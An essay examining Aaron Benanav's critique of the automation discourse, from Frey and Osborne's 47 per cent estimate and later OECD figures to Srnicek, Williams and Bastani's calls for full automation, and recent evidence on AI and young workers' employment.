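# Aaron Benanav's critique of the automation theorists, from Brynjolfsson and McAfee to Bastani

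## What Benanav means by the automation discourse, and why he says it recurs

Aaron Benanav is an economic historian at Cornell University who studies unemployment. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Robert Brenner, the Marxist historian who traced a "long downturn" in the world economy since the 1970s. Benanav's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his main texts on automation: two essays in the journal *New Left Review* in 2019, and the book that grew out of them, *Automation and the Future of Work*, in 2020. He returned to the subject after the arrival of ChatGPT, in an article for the New Statesman, *Is AI-led job displacement about to reshape the economy?* (2023), and in the preface to the book's Brazilian edition, which his publisher posted in June 2025 as *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*

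In these texts he argues with writers who expect machines to take over most human work. He calls their shared theory the automation discourse, and the writers automation theorists. They include liberals such as Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and Martin Ford, and socialists such as Nick Srnicek, Alex Williams and Aaron Bastani. Politicians took up the theory too. Barack Obama warned in his farewell address that automation would make many good middle-class jobs obsolete, and Andrew Yang built a campaign for the American presidency on it. In the book's first chapter, which a Russian journal published in translation as *Дискурс автоматизации* (2022), Benanav reduces the theory to four propositions:

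1. Ever more capable machines are already displacing workers. The result is rising technological unemployment, the kind that appears when machines replace workers faster than new jobs arise.
2. This displacement is a sign that a largely automated society is close, one in which machines and intelligent computers do nearly all the work.
3. Automation ought to free humanity from toil. But most people have to work in order to live, so the dream may turn into a nightmare.
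4. Only a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no condition of work, can prevent a catastrophe of mass unemployment.

Not everyone in this literature holds all four propositions. In his footnotes, Benanav sets apart Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to produce utopia without any change in society. He also notes that Carl Frey does not think automation must end work, and that Daniel Susskind thinks it must but doubts that UBI is the answer. An argument against one proposition may therefore leave some of these theorists' views unaffected.

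Benanav shares the automation theorists' worry about weak demand for labour (how much work employers want to hire), but he disagrees about the cause. He attributes it to slower job creation caused by slowing economic growth, not to faster job destruction caused by technology. In the preface to the German edition, *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, he calls the true cause almost the opposite of the one the theorists give, since output per worker has been growing more and more slowly. He adds that the shortage of work usually shows up as under-employment, where people have jobs but too few hours, too little pay or too little security, and seldom as mass unemployment.

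### Replacing workers and making them more productive

Benanav uses "automation" more narrowly than most people do, to mean labour-substituting technology, which eliminates a whole job category. His standard example is the telephone switchboard operator, a job no telephone company will ever hire for again, however many calls people make.

Labour-augmenting technology makes each worker more productive while the job category survives. New machinery on a car assembly line, for example, lets a company build the same number of cars with fewer line workers, but line work still exists, and the number of jobs depends on how many cars the company makes. If each worker turns out a tenth more cars and output also rises by a tenth, the company needs as many workers as before. If output rises by less, jobs disappear without any automation as Benanav defines it, which he thinks is the usual case.

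His argument depends partly on this definition. A line worker who loses a job this way might well blame the machinery, while Benanav would blame the slow growth of output. Both would be partly right, because the job would have survived if either the machinery or the growth of output had been different. Benanav acknowledges this, and he expects both kinds of technology to put many people out of work.

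He also admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a shop installs four self-service checkouts and assigns one employee to watch them. Benanav asks whether the occupation of cashier has begun to vanish or each cashier now runs three extra machines. Forecasts depend on the answer. The famous estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs are at high risk reflects the more drastic reading, in which occupations vanish. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk and expected another 32 per cent to change substantially.

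Economists still make much the same distinction about artificial intelligence. In Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), switchboard operators are again the example of workers whom a technology replaces outright. The blogger's own job is the contrasting example, since the internet has made it far easier to look up the articles that other people cite. The post discusses work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who call a technology pro-worker when it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. This test is stricter than asking whether the job category survives. Taxi driving survived satellite navigation, but as Benanav observes, drivers no longer need the local knowledge that once made them skilled.

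Benanav's own figures show how hard it is to count the jobs lost to automation. In the book he cites an estimate that 57 per cent of the kinds of work people did in the 1960s no longer exist, as a reason to doubt that anything new is under way. In the New Statesman three years later he wrote that technology fully automated few jobs out of existence in the twentieth century. He named lift operators, film projectionists and travel agents and found it hard to think of more. He argued that most jobs changed in content, as when longshoremen stopped carrying cargo by hand and began to operate cranes. Both statements can be true only if most of the kinds of work that no longer exist disappeared for reasons other than full automation. In that case the 57 per cent is a poor guide to how much automation is normal.

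### Two centuries of forecasts

Benanav argues that the theory of a coming age of automation comes and goes, even though technical change is constant. He finds it first in the 1830s, in Charles Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), John Adolphus Etzler's *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labour* (1833) and Andrew Ure's *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). All three writers predicted factories that would need few workers, or none except to mind the machines. They strongly influenced Karl Marx, who argued in *Capital* that systems of interacting machines were pushing human labour out of the centre of economic life. Benanav thinks Marx was partly right, because direct human labour plays a much smaller role in the core industries than it used to.

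The next wave came in the 1930s. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", fearing that new technologies would for a time eliminate jobs faster than they created them. Daniel Akst, in *Automation Anxiety*, a history of such worries, stresses that Keynes thought the problem temporary. Benanav draws instead on Keynes's discovery that a capitalist economy has no mechanism that automatically produces full employment. On that reading, machines are only one of the ways an economy can end up short of jobs.

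A vice-president of Ford coined the word "automation" in 1947 for devices that moved parts from one machine to the next. *Automation Now and Then* (Bassett and Roberts, 2019) describes how its meaning broadened. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1948 that a second industrial revolution would devalue the brain as the first had devalued the arm. The average person would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". In the 1950s, the consultant John Diebold adopted Wiener's ideas and applied the new word to whole production processes under automatic control, and to office work. But as the first speaker at a US congressional committee's hearings on automation in 1956, Diebold doubted that mass unemployment would follow. The committee's chairman reported that no witness had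 opposed the technology.

Anxiety peaked in the following decade. In 1962 Donald Michael published *The Silent Conquest*, a pamphlet on "cybernation", his word for automation combined with computers, and the *New York Times* reported it on the front page as a forecast of vast job losses. Two years later a group of 32 social critics and economists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, about revolutions in weapons, human rights and cybernation. They wrote that cybernation led to "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". Because the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, they argued, every family should have an adequate income as a matter of right. They feared that if government did not act, society would become efficient but dehumanised. Nearly all of Benanav's four propositions appear in the memorandum, half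 a century before the books he criticises.

It is odd, then, that his book's list of waves (the 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s) skips the 1960s. He plainly knows the decade's literature, since he counts Herbert Marcuse, James Boggs and André Gorz among the most perceptive socialists of the century and says they were automation theorists or drew inspiration from them. Boggs, a Detroit car worker and civil rights activist, signed *The Triple Revolution*.

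President Johnson responded to the scare in 1964 by setting up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in 1966. According to Akst, its members rejected the claim that technology caused much of the country's unemployment. They did call it "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers". They also observed that unemployment fell mainly on people with little education or skill, and asked whether technical progress might leave many of them stranded.

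The commissioners anticipated part of Benanav's position. Like him, they distinguished between machines displacing particular workers and the cause of unemployment in general. But they described the displacement as temporary, while Benanav describes a shortage of work that has lasted for decades and extends to poor countries. He complains that more recent critics of the automation theorists explain weak demand for labour only in rich countries and offer no vision of social change adequate to the problem. At least the first complaint also applies to the commission, since its subject was American unemployment.

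The key document for the 1980s is a 1983 article by the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief on technology and the distribution of income. There is little other evidence of a popular scare in that decade. Akst recalls that Americans mostly blamed Japanese imports for their economic troubles in the 1970s and 1980s. Bassett and Roberts find that left-wing writers on computing had by then largely moved on from the end of work to questions about knowledge and information.

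Automation forecasts became common again in the 2010s, and in the 2025 preface Benanav treats the excitement over generative AI as another recurrence. He notes that researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania produced a figure of 49 per cent in 2023, ten years after the famous figure of 47 per cent.

### Why the theory returns

Benanav attributes the pattern to a recurring fear combined with a sound piece of economics. The fear is that there are too few jobs for too many people. When work is hard to find and wages stall, people begin to doubt that a society organised around labour markets can go on. They look for a cause, and machines are a visible one.

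The economic argument comes from Leontief. Prices can steer an economy only if most people have money to spend, and most people get their money from wages. Modern technology raised output enormously, but human labour remained central to most kinds of production, so workers went on earning wages and buying goods. Nothing guarantees that this will last. If machines made large numbers of workers unnecessary, those people would lose their wages, prices would no longer reflect what they wanted, and the market would stop working. Benanav regards this as a real insight, but he disagrees with the claim the automation theorists add to it, that the decisive breakthrough has already happened.

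This explains why he writes about them with some warmth. In a New Statesman profile of January 2021 he comes across as both critic and sympathiser, and in the book he credits them with doing more than anyone else he had read to think through how a society after capitalism might work. Srnicek and Williams, who had criticised the journal in which he published as a student, first led him to this literature.

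Benanav's explanation that the automation discourse returns when jobs are scarce fits some periods better than others. It fits the Depression of the 1930s and the long aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. It also fits the early 1960s fairly well, since American unemployment stayed high and touched seven per cent. It does not fit the 1950s, when talk of automation flourished even though a congressional committee remarked in 1956 on the country's prosperity and high employment. The 1970s and 1980s are also awkward for it, because economic trouble then led people to blame foreign competitors. Benanav knows that a shortage of jobs can prompt other theories, and he mentions Malthusian worries about overpopulation and antisemitic fantasies about bankers. He also says that the discourse returns for a mixture of structural and contingent reasons, which is surely right but leaves it unclear what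 evidence would count against him. Job scarcity seems to strengthen the automation theory when it is already around, but not to trigger it every time.

Bassett and Roberts can account for the 1950s more easily, because they explain the recurrence through culture. They borrow from the media historian Erkki Huhtamo the idea of a *topos*, a ready-made pattern that people use to interpret new experiences. Each generation meets a new machine, compares it with a human being, and revives old hopes and fears to make sense of it. This can happen well before the machines are common. In mid-1961 only 5,371 computers were at work in the United States, and the military owned 40 per cent of them. The cultural account explains why the forecasts sound so alike from one wave to the next. It explains their timing less well, since new machines appear in every decade but scares do not. Huhtamo suggests that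 these patterns return in moments of crisis, which brings the cultural account closer to Benanav's.

Benanav differs from Bassett and Roberts mainly in asking whether machines are in fact causing the shortage of jobs, which he thinks economic statistics can settle. Bassett and Roberts set that question aside and object to the assumption that today's writers understand technology better than their predecessors did. They see this assumption in Ford's claim that *The Triple Revolution* sounded the alarm too soon, when computing was in its infancy. The claim is condescending, but Ford arguably has a point, since a country with 5,371 computers was not a fair test of what computers would do to employment.

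### How much the false alarms prove

Benanav writes in the book that the breakthroughs the theorists predict could still arrive at any time, even though earlier predictions failed. He gives the example of an artificial general intelligence, which could abolish many occupations at once.

The record should still make a reader more cautious. Clever and well-informed people have been confidently wrong about this several times, so their confidence is weak evidence. But it matters why they were wrong. Akst describes a quarrel in the 1960s between the economists Robert Heilbroner and Herbert Simon. Heilbroner, who signed *The Triple Revolution*, believed that demand for goods and services would hit a ceiling, after which rising productivity could only destroy jobs. Simon answered that people would think of ways to spend the money. Simon won that argument, although he also expected family incomes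 to rise far more by the early 2000s than they did, because he did not foresee the stagnation of middle-class pay.

Benanav's argument makes it harder to take comfort from history. Earlier waves of machinery did less harm than people feared partly because output and spending grew fast enough to create new work, and he argues that such growth has faded. A given amount of labour-saving technology should therefore do more damage now than in 1964. Benanav accepts that technology can be a secondary cause of weak demand for labour in a slow economy.

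Leontief's point further limits what the failed forecasts can teach. They all date from times when human labour remained central to most production, so the record shows that economies adapt well under that condition, but not what happens if it fails. When Benanav writes in 2025 that the AI bubble will inevitably burst, he relies on claims about the limits of neural networks. Those claims need evidence about neural networks, which the earlier examples of Babbage and Keynes cannot provide.

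In the book he puts the issue more carefully. He takes it as certain that new technology will destroy more jobs, and asks whether robotics and artificial intelligence have sped up job destruction and slowed job creation so much that a growing number of people are already permanently out of work.

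## Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Ford, and Frey and Osborne on machines replacing jobs

The 2010s fear of machines replacing jobs began with a change in what computers could do. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers take over routine tasks, those whose rules a programmer can write down. They gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task. Ten years later Google had driverless cars on the road, because machine learning lets a computer work out rules from data. Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, used this example in *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 Oxford working paper, to argue that the list of things only people could do was shrinking quickly.

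Frey and Osborne agreed that earlier fears of technological unemployment had proved exaggerated, because spending on other products had created other jobs. Displaced workers had been able to do those jobs by learning new skills, but Frey and Osborne feared that this would become harder once computers took on mental work as well. They cited evidence that demand for skilled workers had been falling for a decade, and that highly skilled people were taking jobs from the less skilled, some of whom then left the labour force.

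### Who gets the bounty

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who were both at MIT, are optimists about technology. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014) they predicted an enormous "bounty" of goods and services, but they worried about who would get it, since no economic law guarantees that most workers will benefit. They thought falling demand for labour was already holding down wages while the owners of capital took a growing share of income. They warned that such inequality could slow innovation in the long run.

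Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, is gloomier. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015) he describes a tipping point beyond which the whole economy needs less labour. Like Leontief, he worries that people who lose their wages can no longer buy what firms sell. He is even more afraid that the economy might adapt to the loss of its customers by producing for a small elite, in an "automated feudalism" where most people are superfluous.

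Their remedies differ too. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mostly want faster growth, through better schools, more research, new infrastructure and help for new companies. For the long run they favour a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings. If the state paid half the gap between a person's earnings and $20,000, for example, someone without a job would get $10,000 and someone earning $10,000 would get $5,000. They prefer this to a universal basic income because they think people need work for more than the money. Ford doubts that education can help for long, because there may be too few skilled jobs for the people it trains, and he proposes a basic income.

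In his 2019 essay for New Left Review, Benanav groups the three as writers who think retraining will not be enough and want some guaranteed income besides wages. This fairly summarises their long-term proposals. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee want to keep people in work and subsidise them, so they do not believe that only a UBI can prevent a catastrophe. Frey and Osborne do not believe this either, and they end their paper by advising workers to acquire creative and social skills.

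### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne's famous figure is a job-exposure estimate, meaning an estimate of the share of jobs that a technology could in principle perform. They started with O\*NET, an American government database that describes each occupation's tasks and scores the skills and abilities it requires. After matching it to official employment data, they had 702 occupations, which covered 97 per cent of American jobs.

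They and a group of machine-learning researchers then chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each by hand, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. They read the job descriptions and asked whether the best available equipment could do the work, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks.

To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, they needed to know what made a job hard to automate. The engineering literature and a workshop at Oxford pointed them to three bottlenecks: handling irregular objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and dealing with people. They picked nine O\*NET scores to measure them:

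- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- for creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb counts as low and open-heart surgery as high.

Next they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It combined an occupation's nine scores into a single number, f, and converted f into a probability of automation with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). An f of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability passes 0.7 when f reaches about 0.85. They used a Gaussian process, a type of classifier that allows for interactions between scores, so that one can matter only when another is high. To check it, they trained it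 on half of the 70 occupations and compared its answers for the other half with their own labels, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It averaged 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This means that the experts had labelled the jobs consistently, but the test could not show whether the labels were correct.

Frey and Osborne sorted occupations by their probability of automation. Those above 0.7, which they classed as high-risk, accounted for 47 per cent of American employment in 2010. Another 19 per cent was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent was in those below 0.3. Most jobs in transport, office support and production were high-risk, along with many in sales and services. Most managers, teachers, health workers, engineers and scientists were in low-risk occupations.

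The classifier sometimes contradicted the experts' labels, for example by classing waiters as automatable. In their 2018 article *Automation and the future of work – understanding the numbers*, Frey and Osborne wrote that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had since proved the classifier right. They did not mention that Eatsa closed most of its restaurants in 2017, as Benanav points out in New Left Review. Eatsa's opening was enough to support a claim about technical capability, since it showed that a restaurant could operate without waiters, but it did not show that such a restaurant would be profitable.

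### What they did and did not predict

Frey and Osborne called 47 per cent of jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out any jobs that the technology might create. Benanav misstated their finding when he told readers of the New Statesman that, according to them, 47 per cent of jobs "would disappear" within one to two decades. In 2018 Frey and Osborne said that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They did not find the 47 per cent figure extraordinary, noting that the share of Americans working in agriculture has fallen from over 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now.

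Benanav's paraphrase is wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because *The Future of Employment* does contain predictions. Frey and Osborne wrote that computers were likely to replace most transport and logistics workers and the bulk of office support staff in a first wave, before progress slowed for a time. They also told readers to treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the riskiest occupations automated relatively soon.

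Benanav also misdescribes Frey and Osborne's method. In the 2025 preface, he writes that an occupation counted as at risk once experts judged enough of its tasks automatable, typically more than half. But when Frey and Osborne labelled occupations by hand, they counted one as automatable only if all its tasks were, and their cut-off of 0.7 is a probability, not a share of tasks.

### Benanav's objections

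His main objections do not depend on these slips. One is that Frey and Osborne never studied real workplaces and relied on experts' guesses about what machines could do. This is true of the 70 hand labels, and the classifier would have carried any errors in them over to the other 632 occupations. Benanav adds that they adapted their technique from attempts to predict which jobs would move abroad. They say so themselves and admit that some of those attempts gave odd results, with lawyers and judges rated among the easiest jobs to move and telephone operators rated almost impossible to move.

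Benanav also objects that jobs with the same title differ between workplaces. A lathe operator in Germany does different work from one in India, and even American workplaces vary more than O\*NET suggests. Frey and Osborne had already answered other critics on this point in 2018. They said a cashier's job is much the same everywhere, and that employers can simplify a job to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different work depending on the soil and the weather, but in rich countries nearly all of them ended up using tractors. This is a good answer for changes over half a century, but it is less convincing for changes over ten or twenty years.

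Employers may also not want the machines. According to Benanav, programming, optimising and maintaining an industrial robot typically costs three times as much as the robot, so small firms with varied products see little reason to buy one. Volkswagen added robots to its assembly lines in the 2010s, while Toyota removed some so that its factories could respond faster to changes in sales. Labour law and union agreements also affect whether employers automate. Frey and Osborne had acknowledged that their estimate left out wages, the price of capital, regulation and political resistance, among other factors. The objection therefore does not refute their estimate of technical potential, but it is a strong reason not to use that estimate as a forecast of unemployment.

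### Why other researchers got 9 and 14 per cent

Benanav relies on later, lower estimates, but he muddles their dates. In the New Statesman he says that OECD researchers redid the calculation in 2016 and found that less than 10 per cent of American jobs were likely to be automated. In the 2025 preface he dates the OECD's recalculation to 2017 and gives the result as 14 per cent.

The 9 and 14 per cent figures come from separate studies. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, with 6 per cent in Korea and 12 per cent in Austria. The 14 per cent figure comes from a working paper on 32 countries, which the OECD released in March 2018, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported*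 (2018). A later OECD report notes that the same method gave 10 per cent for the United States, which is the figure to compare with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent.

Both teams used an international survey in which individual workers describe what they do, so a bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients can get a lower risk score than one who only enters figures. Frey and Osborne thought such differences were too small to explain the gap. They also objected that Arntz and her colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income in their model. In such a model, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They accepted that the 2018 study avoided this mistake, but said its simpler model matched the hand labels less well.

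Those hand labels were still Frey and Osborne's own. Neither team had any other data on which jobs machines could do, so the lower estimates are just as open to Benanav's complaint about guesswork as the original. They also depend on the cut-off. The 14 per cent covers only jobs with a probability of automation above 70 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the headline figure would have been 46 per cent, because it would have included the 32 per cent of jobs that the researchers expected to change substantially.

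### The estimate for language models

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania published *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimates how exposed jobs are to large language models. Human raters and GPT-4 assessed tasks in O\*NET, counting a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality of the work.

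Benanav dismisses this as a repeat of the 2013 method. In the New Statesman he makes fun of a ranking that put clergymen and central bankers among the most exposed, and he expects further research to bring the headline figure down to 10 per cent of jobs or less. He reports that figure both as 49 per cent of jobs under threat and as 49 per cent of workers' tasks, but Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that up to 49 per cent of workers could have at least half their tasks exposed once other technologies complemented the models. That estimate may be the source of the threshold of half a job's tasks that Benanav attributes to both studies.

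They also said that their measure did not distinguish between labour-substituting and labour-augmenting uses. A lawyer who can draft contracts in half the time counts as exposed, whether the firm then employs fewer lawyers or more. Benanav insists on this distinction himself, so he would have done better to criticise the people who read exposure as job loss.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

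In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable. Between 2008 and 2018 employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly more than the 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49 per cent, customer service representatives by 32 per cent and heavy lorry drivers by 9 per cent. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and computer programmers by 41 per cent. The bureau's researchers attributed most of the decline in telemarketers to caller ID and "do not call" registers, and most of the decline in programmers to offshoring.

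Handel's results support Benanav's claim that most of the supposedly doomed occupations grew, but they are an imperfect test of Frey and Osborne. The period he studies begins five years before their paper, and he chose occupations because writers had mentioned them, not because they had high risk scores. Like Benanav, he treats the 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses.

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021), an OECD paper by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, provided a closer test by following 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country, and no more slowly in those with more jobs at risk. Within countries, however, it grew by only 6 per cent in high-risk jobs, against 18 per cent in low-risk ones. The risk ratings therefore gave some indication of which jobs would do badly, though the catastrophe did not happen. Offshoring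 or older kinds of software could have caused part of this pattern, as Handel's examples of telemarketers and programmers show.

### Frey and Osborne's second thoughts

Ten years after their paper, Frey and Osborne admitted in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that machines could now do tasks they had thought safe from automation. Chatbots could handle many social tasks, at least online, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. Their new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to vanish, but thought people would keep doing work that depends on meeting in person or on long relationships.

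Even so, Frey and Osborne did not expect widespread job losses. They did not consider generative AI, in its current form, an automation technology, since someone still has to write the prompt and choose among the results. They compared it to Uber, which used satellite navigation to open taxi driving to newcomers. Drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent where Uber arrived. Similarly, they expected language models to let average writers and designers undercut better ones. Their view is close to that of Benanav, who expects AI mainly to de-skill work and hold down pay.

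Frey and Osborne also agree with Benanav that counting automatable tasks is a poor way to predict whether a job will survive, but for the opposite reason. Benanav thinks it exaggerates the danger, because workers shift to the tasks that remain, while Frey and Osborne think it can miss the danger altogether. Lamplighters, for example, lost their jobs when cities began to control electric lights from substations, even though no machine had taken over the task of climbing lamp-posts.

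Frey and Osborne suggested in 2023 that language models might already be near their upper limit, but the models have improved enormously since then. This weakens the two authors' reassurance about jobs, which they made conditional on there being no major breakthroughs.

### Workers exposed to AI since 2022

Brynjolfsson has since produced some of the most discussed evidence that AI is hurting young workers. With Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, he used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare people of different ages in the same occupations before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. The authors call these young workers "canaries in the coal mine". Young software developers and customer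 service representatives did especially badly, while employment of their older colleagues held steady or grew.

The timing is a problem for this interpretation. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and that two other papers date the fall in hiring to the months between then and ChatGPT's release. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes beginners harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues controlled for such influences, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. An effect of AI is more plausible from then on, because the models were much better and more firms were using them.

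The decline is hard to reconcile with Frey and Osborne's comparison to Uber, which implied that beginners would gain at the expense of experienced workers. In experiments, AI tools tend to help beginners most. But employers may not hire beginners if experienced staff can hand routine research and drafting to a machine.

The SIEPR economists found little sign by mid-2026 that AI had harmed workers as a whole. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and found that since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Only 5 per cent of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many of those reported gains as losses. However, only about 20 per cent of the firms used AI, so the figures are a poor guide to what will happen when most of them do.

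Both findings can be true. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Young workers are also a small part of most occupations. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and SIEPR's economists think AI may be part of the reason.

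## Srnicek, Williams and Bastani on full automation

Some socialists look forward to the automation that Ford fears. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), the left-wing theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. The Pensive Quill's *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016), a review of the book, quotes their call for "a fully automated economy", which would free people from drudgery while producing more and more wealth.

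The demands support one another. Machines would reduce the amount of work, a shorter week would share out what remained, and a basic income would let people turn down bad jobs. Employers would then have to pay more for labour, which would give them a reason to buy more machines. In *Towards a Post-Work World* (2017), a talk at the London School of Economics, Srnicek called for a three-day weekend and "an ethic of play". In *Demanding a Post-Work World* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher reads Srnicek and Williams as advising the labour movement to embrace technological unemployment, which unions usually try to prevent.

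Peter Frase, in *Four Futures* (2016), assumes that automation will happen and asks what kind of society would follow. His answer depends on whether an elite keeps control and whether natural resources run short. Without an elite, society becomes communist if resources are plentiful and socialist if they are scarce. If an elite keeps control and resources are plentiful, the result is "rentism", in which people pay the owners of patents and copyrights for whatever the machines make. If resources are scarce, the elite's rule leads to "exterminism", in which the rich no longer need the poor and may decide to get rid of them.

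### Bastani's luxury communism

Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, coined the phrase "fully automated luxury communism" in 2014. It circulated as an internet meme for five years before he published a book with that title. He argues that capitalism depends on scarcity, while new technology pushes the cost of producing one more unit of many things towards zero. Copying a computer file, for example, already costs almost nothing. Bastani expects robots and AI to push down the cost of labour in the same way, and solar panels and batteries the cost of energy. Asteroids would supply minerals, gene editing would prevent inherited disease, and cultured meat would replace livestock. He thinks politics will determine whether everyone shares in this abundance.

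Reviewers disagree about what worries Bastani most. Radical Philosophy's *Fully automated luxury barbarism* lists five crises in the book: global heating, scarce resources, an ageing population, a growing surplus of poor people and technological unemployment. The reviewer thinks Bastani treats unemployment as the decisive one. Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence*, names climate breakdown instead. If Dale is right, Benanav's evidence about jobs leaves much of Bastani's case unrefuted. Benanav has also moved closer to Bastani on energy, since he now describes solar, wind and batteries as a technological revolution with rapidly falling costs.

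Bastani's first steps are far more conventional than asteroid mining. According to a hostile review, Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he would immediately stop public bodies from outsourcing work to private contractors. He also proposes universal basic services, which Isocracy's *Universal Basic Services and a Federal Job Guarantee (UBS-FJG)* lists as housing, transport, education, healthcare and information, all free at the point of use.

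### What Benanav grants them

In the first of his 2019 essays for New Left Review, Benanav says he is more sympathetic to the left-wing automation theorists than to their critics. He credits the theorists with drawing the world's attention to the shortage of jobs and with trying to imagine a free society when hardly anyone else did.

Benanav also agrees with them that people's incomes should not depend on their work. He would go further and separate income from profit, so that people's livelihoods no longer depended on whether investors expected a good return. He recognises that Srnicek and Williams do not rely on technology alone. He quotes their statement that there is "no necessary progression into a post-work world", and reports their view that only a socialist government could fulfil the promise of full automation.

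### Under-employment instead of a crisis

The automation theorists expect mass unemployment to force governments to act. In the second of his New Left Review essays, Benanav argues that weak demand for labour leads to under-employment instead, and that wealthy elites have already accepted it.

This happens because most people cannot afford to stay unemployed. Harney (2021) explains in *Post-Scarcity without a Fully-Automated World*, a review of Benanav's book, that weak job protection and thin benefits force people who lose their jobs to compete with newcomers for low-quality work. Much of that work is in services, where output per worker is hard to raise, so employers keep prices down by keeping wages down. According to The Nation's *Labor Without Love*, many service jobs exist only because wages are low enough for better-off people to pay others to run their errands. The people with the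 most power to end the shortage of good jobs can therefore benefit from it.

In Benanav and Finn's interview *Automation Isn’t the Cause of Unemployment* (2023), Benanav finds a similar idea in Marx. Marx expected industry to shed workers, but he thought most of them would scrape by on odd jobs and petty trade, earning far less than factory workers. He called them the stagnant surplus population. Benanav thinks the description fits today's informal workers, who make up much of the labour force in poor countries.

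Benanav's best historical example is farming. In 1950 agriculture employed 47 per cent of workers in Italy and 42 per cent in Japan, and by 2010 it employed under 5 per cent in both. Most of the world's workers were still in agriculture in 1983, compared with a quarter when he wrote. He attributes this decline to "nitrogen capitalism", meaning synthetic fertiliser and the industrial farming that came with it, which he considers the greatest destroyer of jobs in the twentieth century. Yet it did not produce a society without work. Many Italian and Japanese farm workers could move into booming factories, but people leaving the land now often end up in informal work.

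But under-employment is harder to measure than unemployment, and a job can be bad for reasons other than a shortage of work. The Nation reviews Benanav's book alongside *Work Won't Love You Back* by the journalist Sarah Jaffe, who points out that factory jobs were usually miserable and dangerous. In her view they became relatively good jobs because workers formed unions, so service workers could improve theirs in the same way. Events during the labour shortages that followed the pandemic lend her some support, as American wages rose rapidly and workers at Starbucks and Amazon won union votes. These gains don't refute a theory about the long run, but they suggest that workers' bargaining power can change faster than Benanav implies.

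### Why a basic income would not be enough

In an interview with Maxwell Neely-Cohen for the magazine *The Believer*, Benanav said that a UBI would be the best policy if the automation theorists were right about the economy. If machines could already produce plenty for everyone, the only remaining problem would be distribution, and handing out money would solve that.

In a slow-growing economy, a generous UBI has to come largely out of other people's income. If a government funds it by taxing profits, investors can refuse to invest, which reduces employment and tax revenue until the government gives in. Socialists call this a capital strike. Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) notes that Benanav raises the same objection to Keynesian public spending, because both policies leave investment decisions to the owners of capital.

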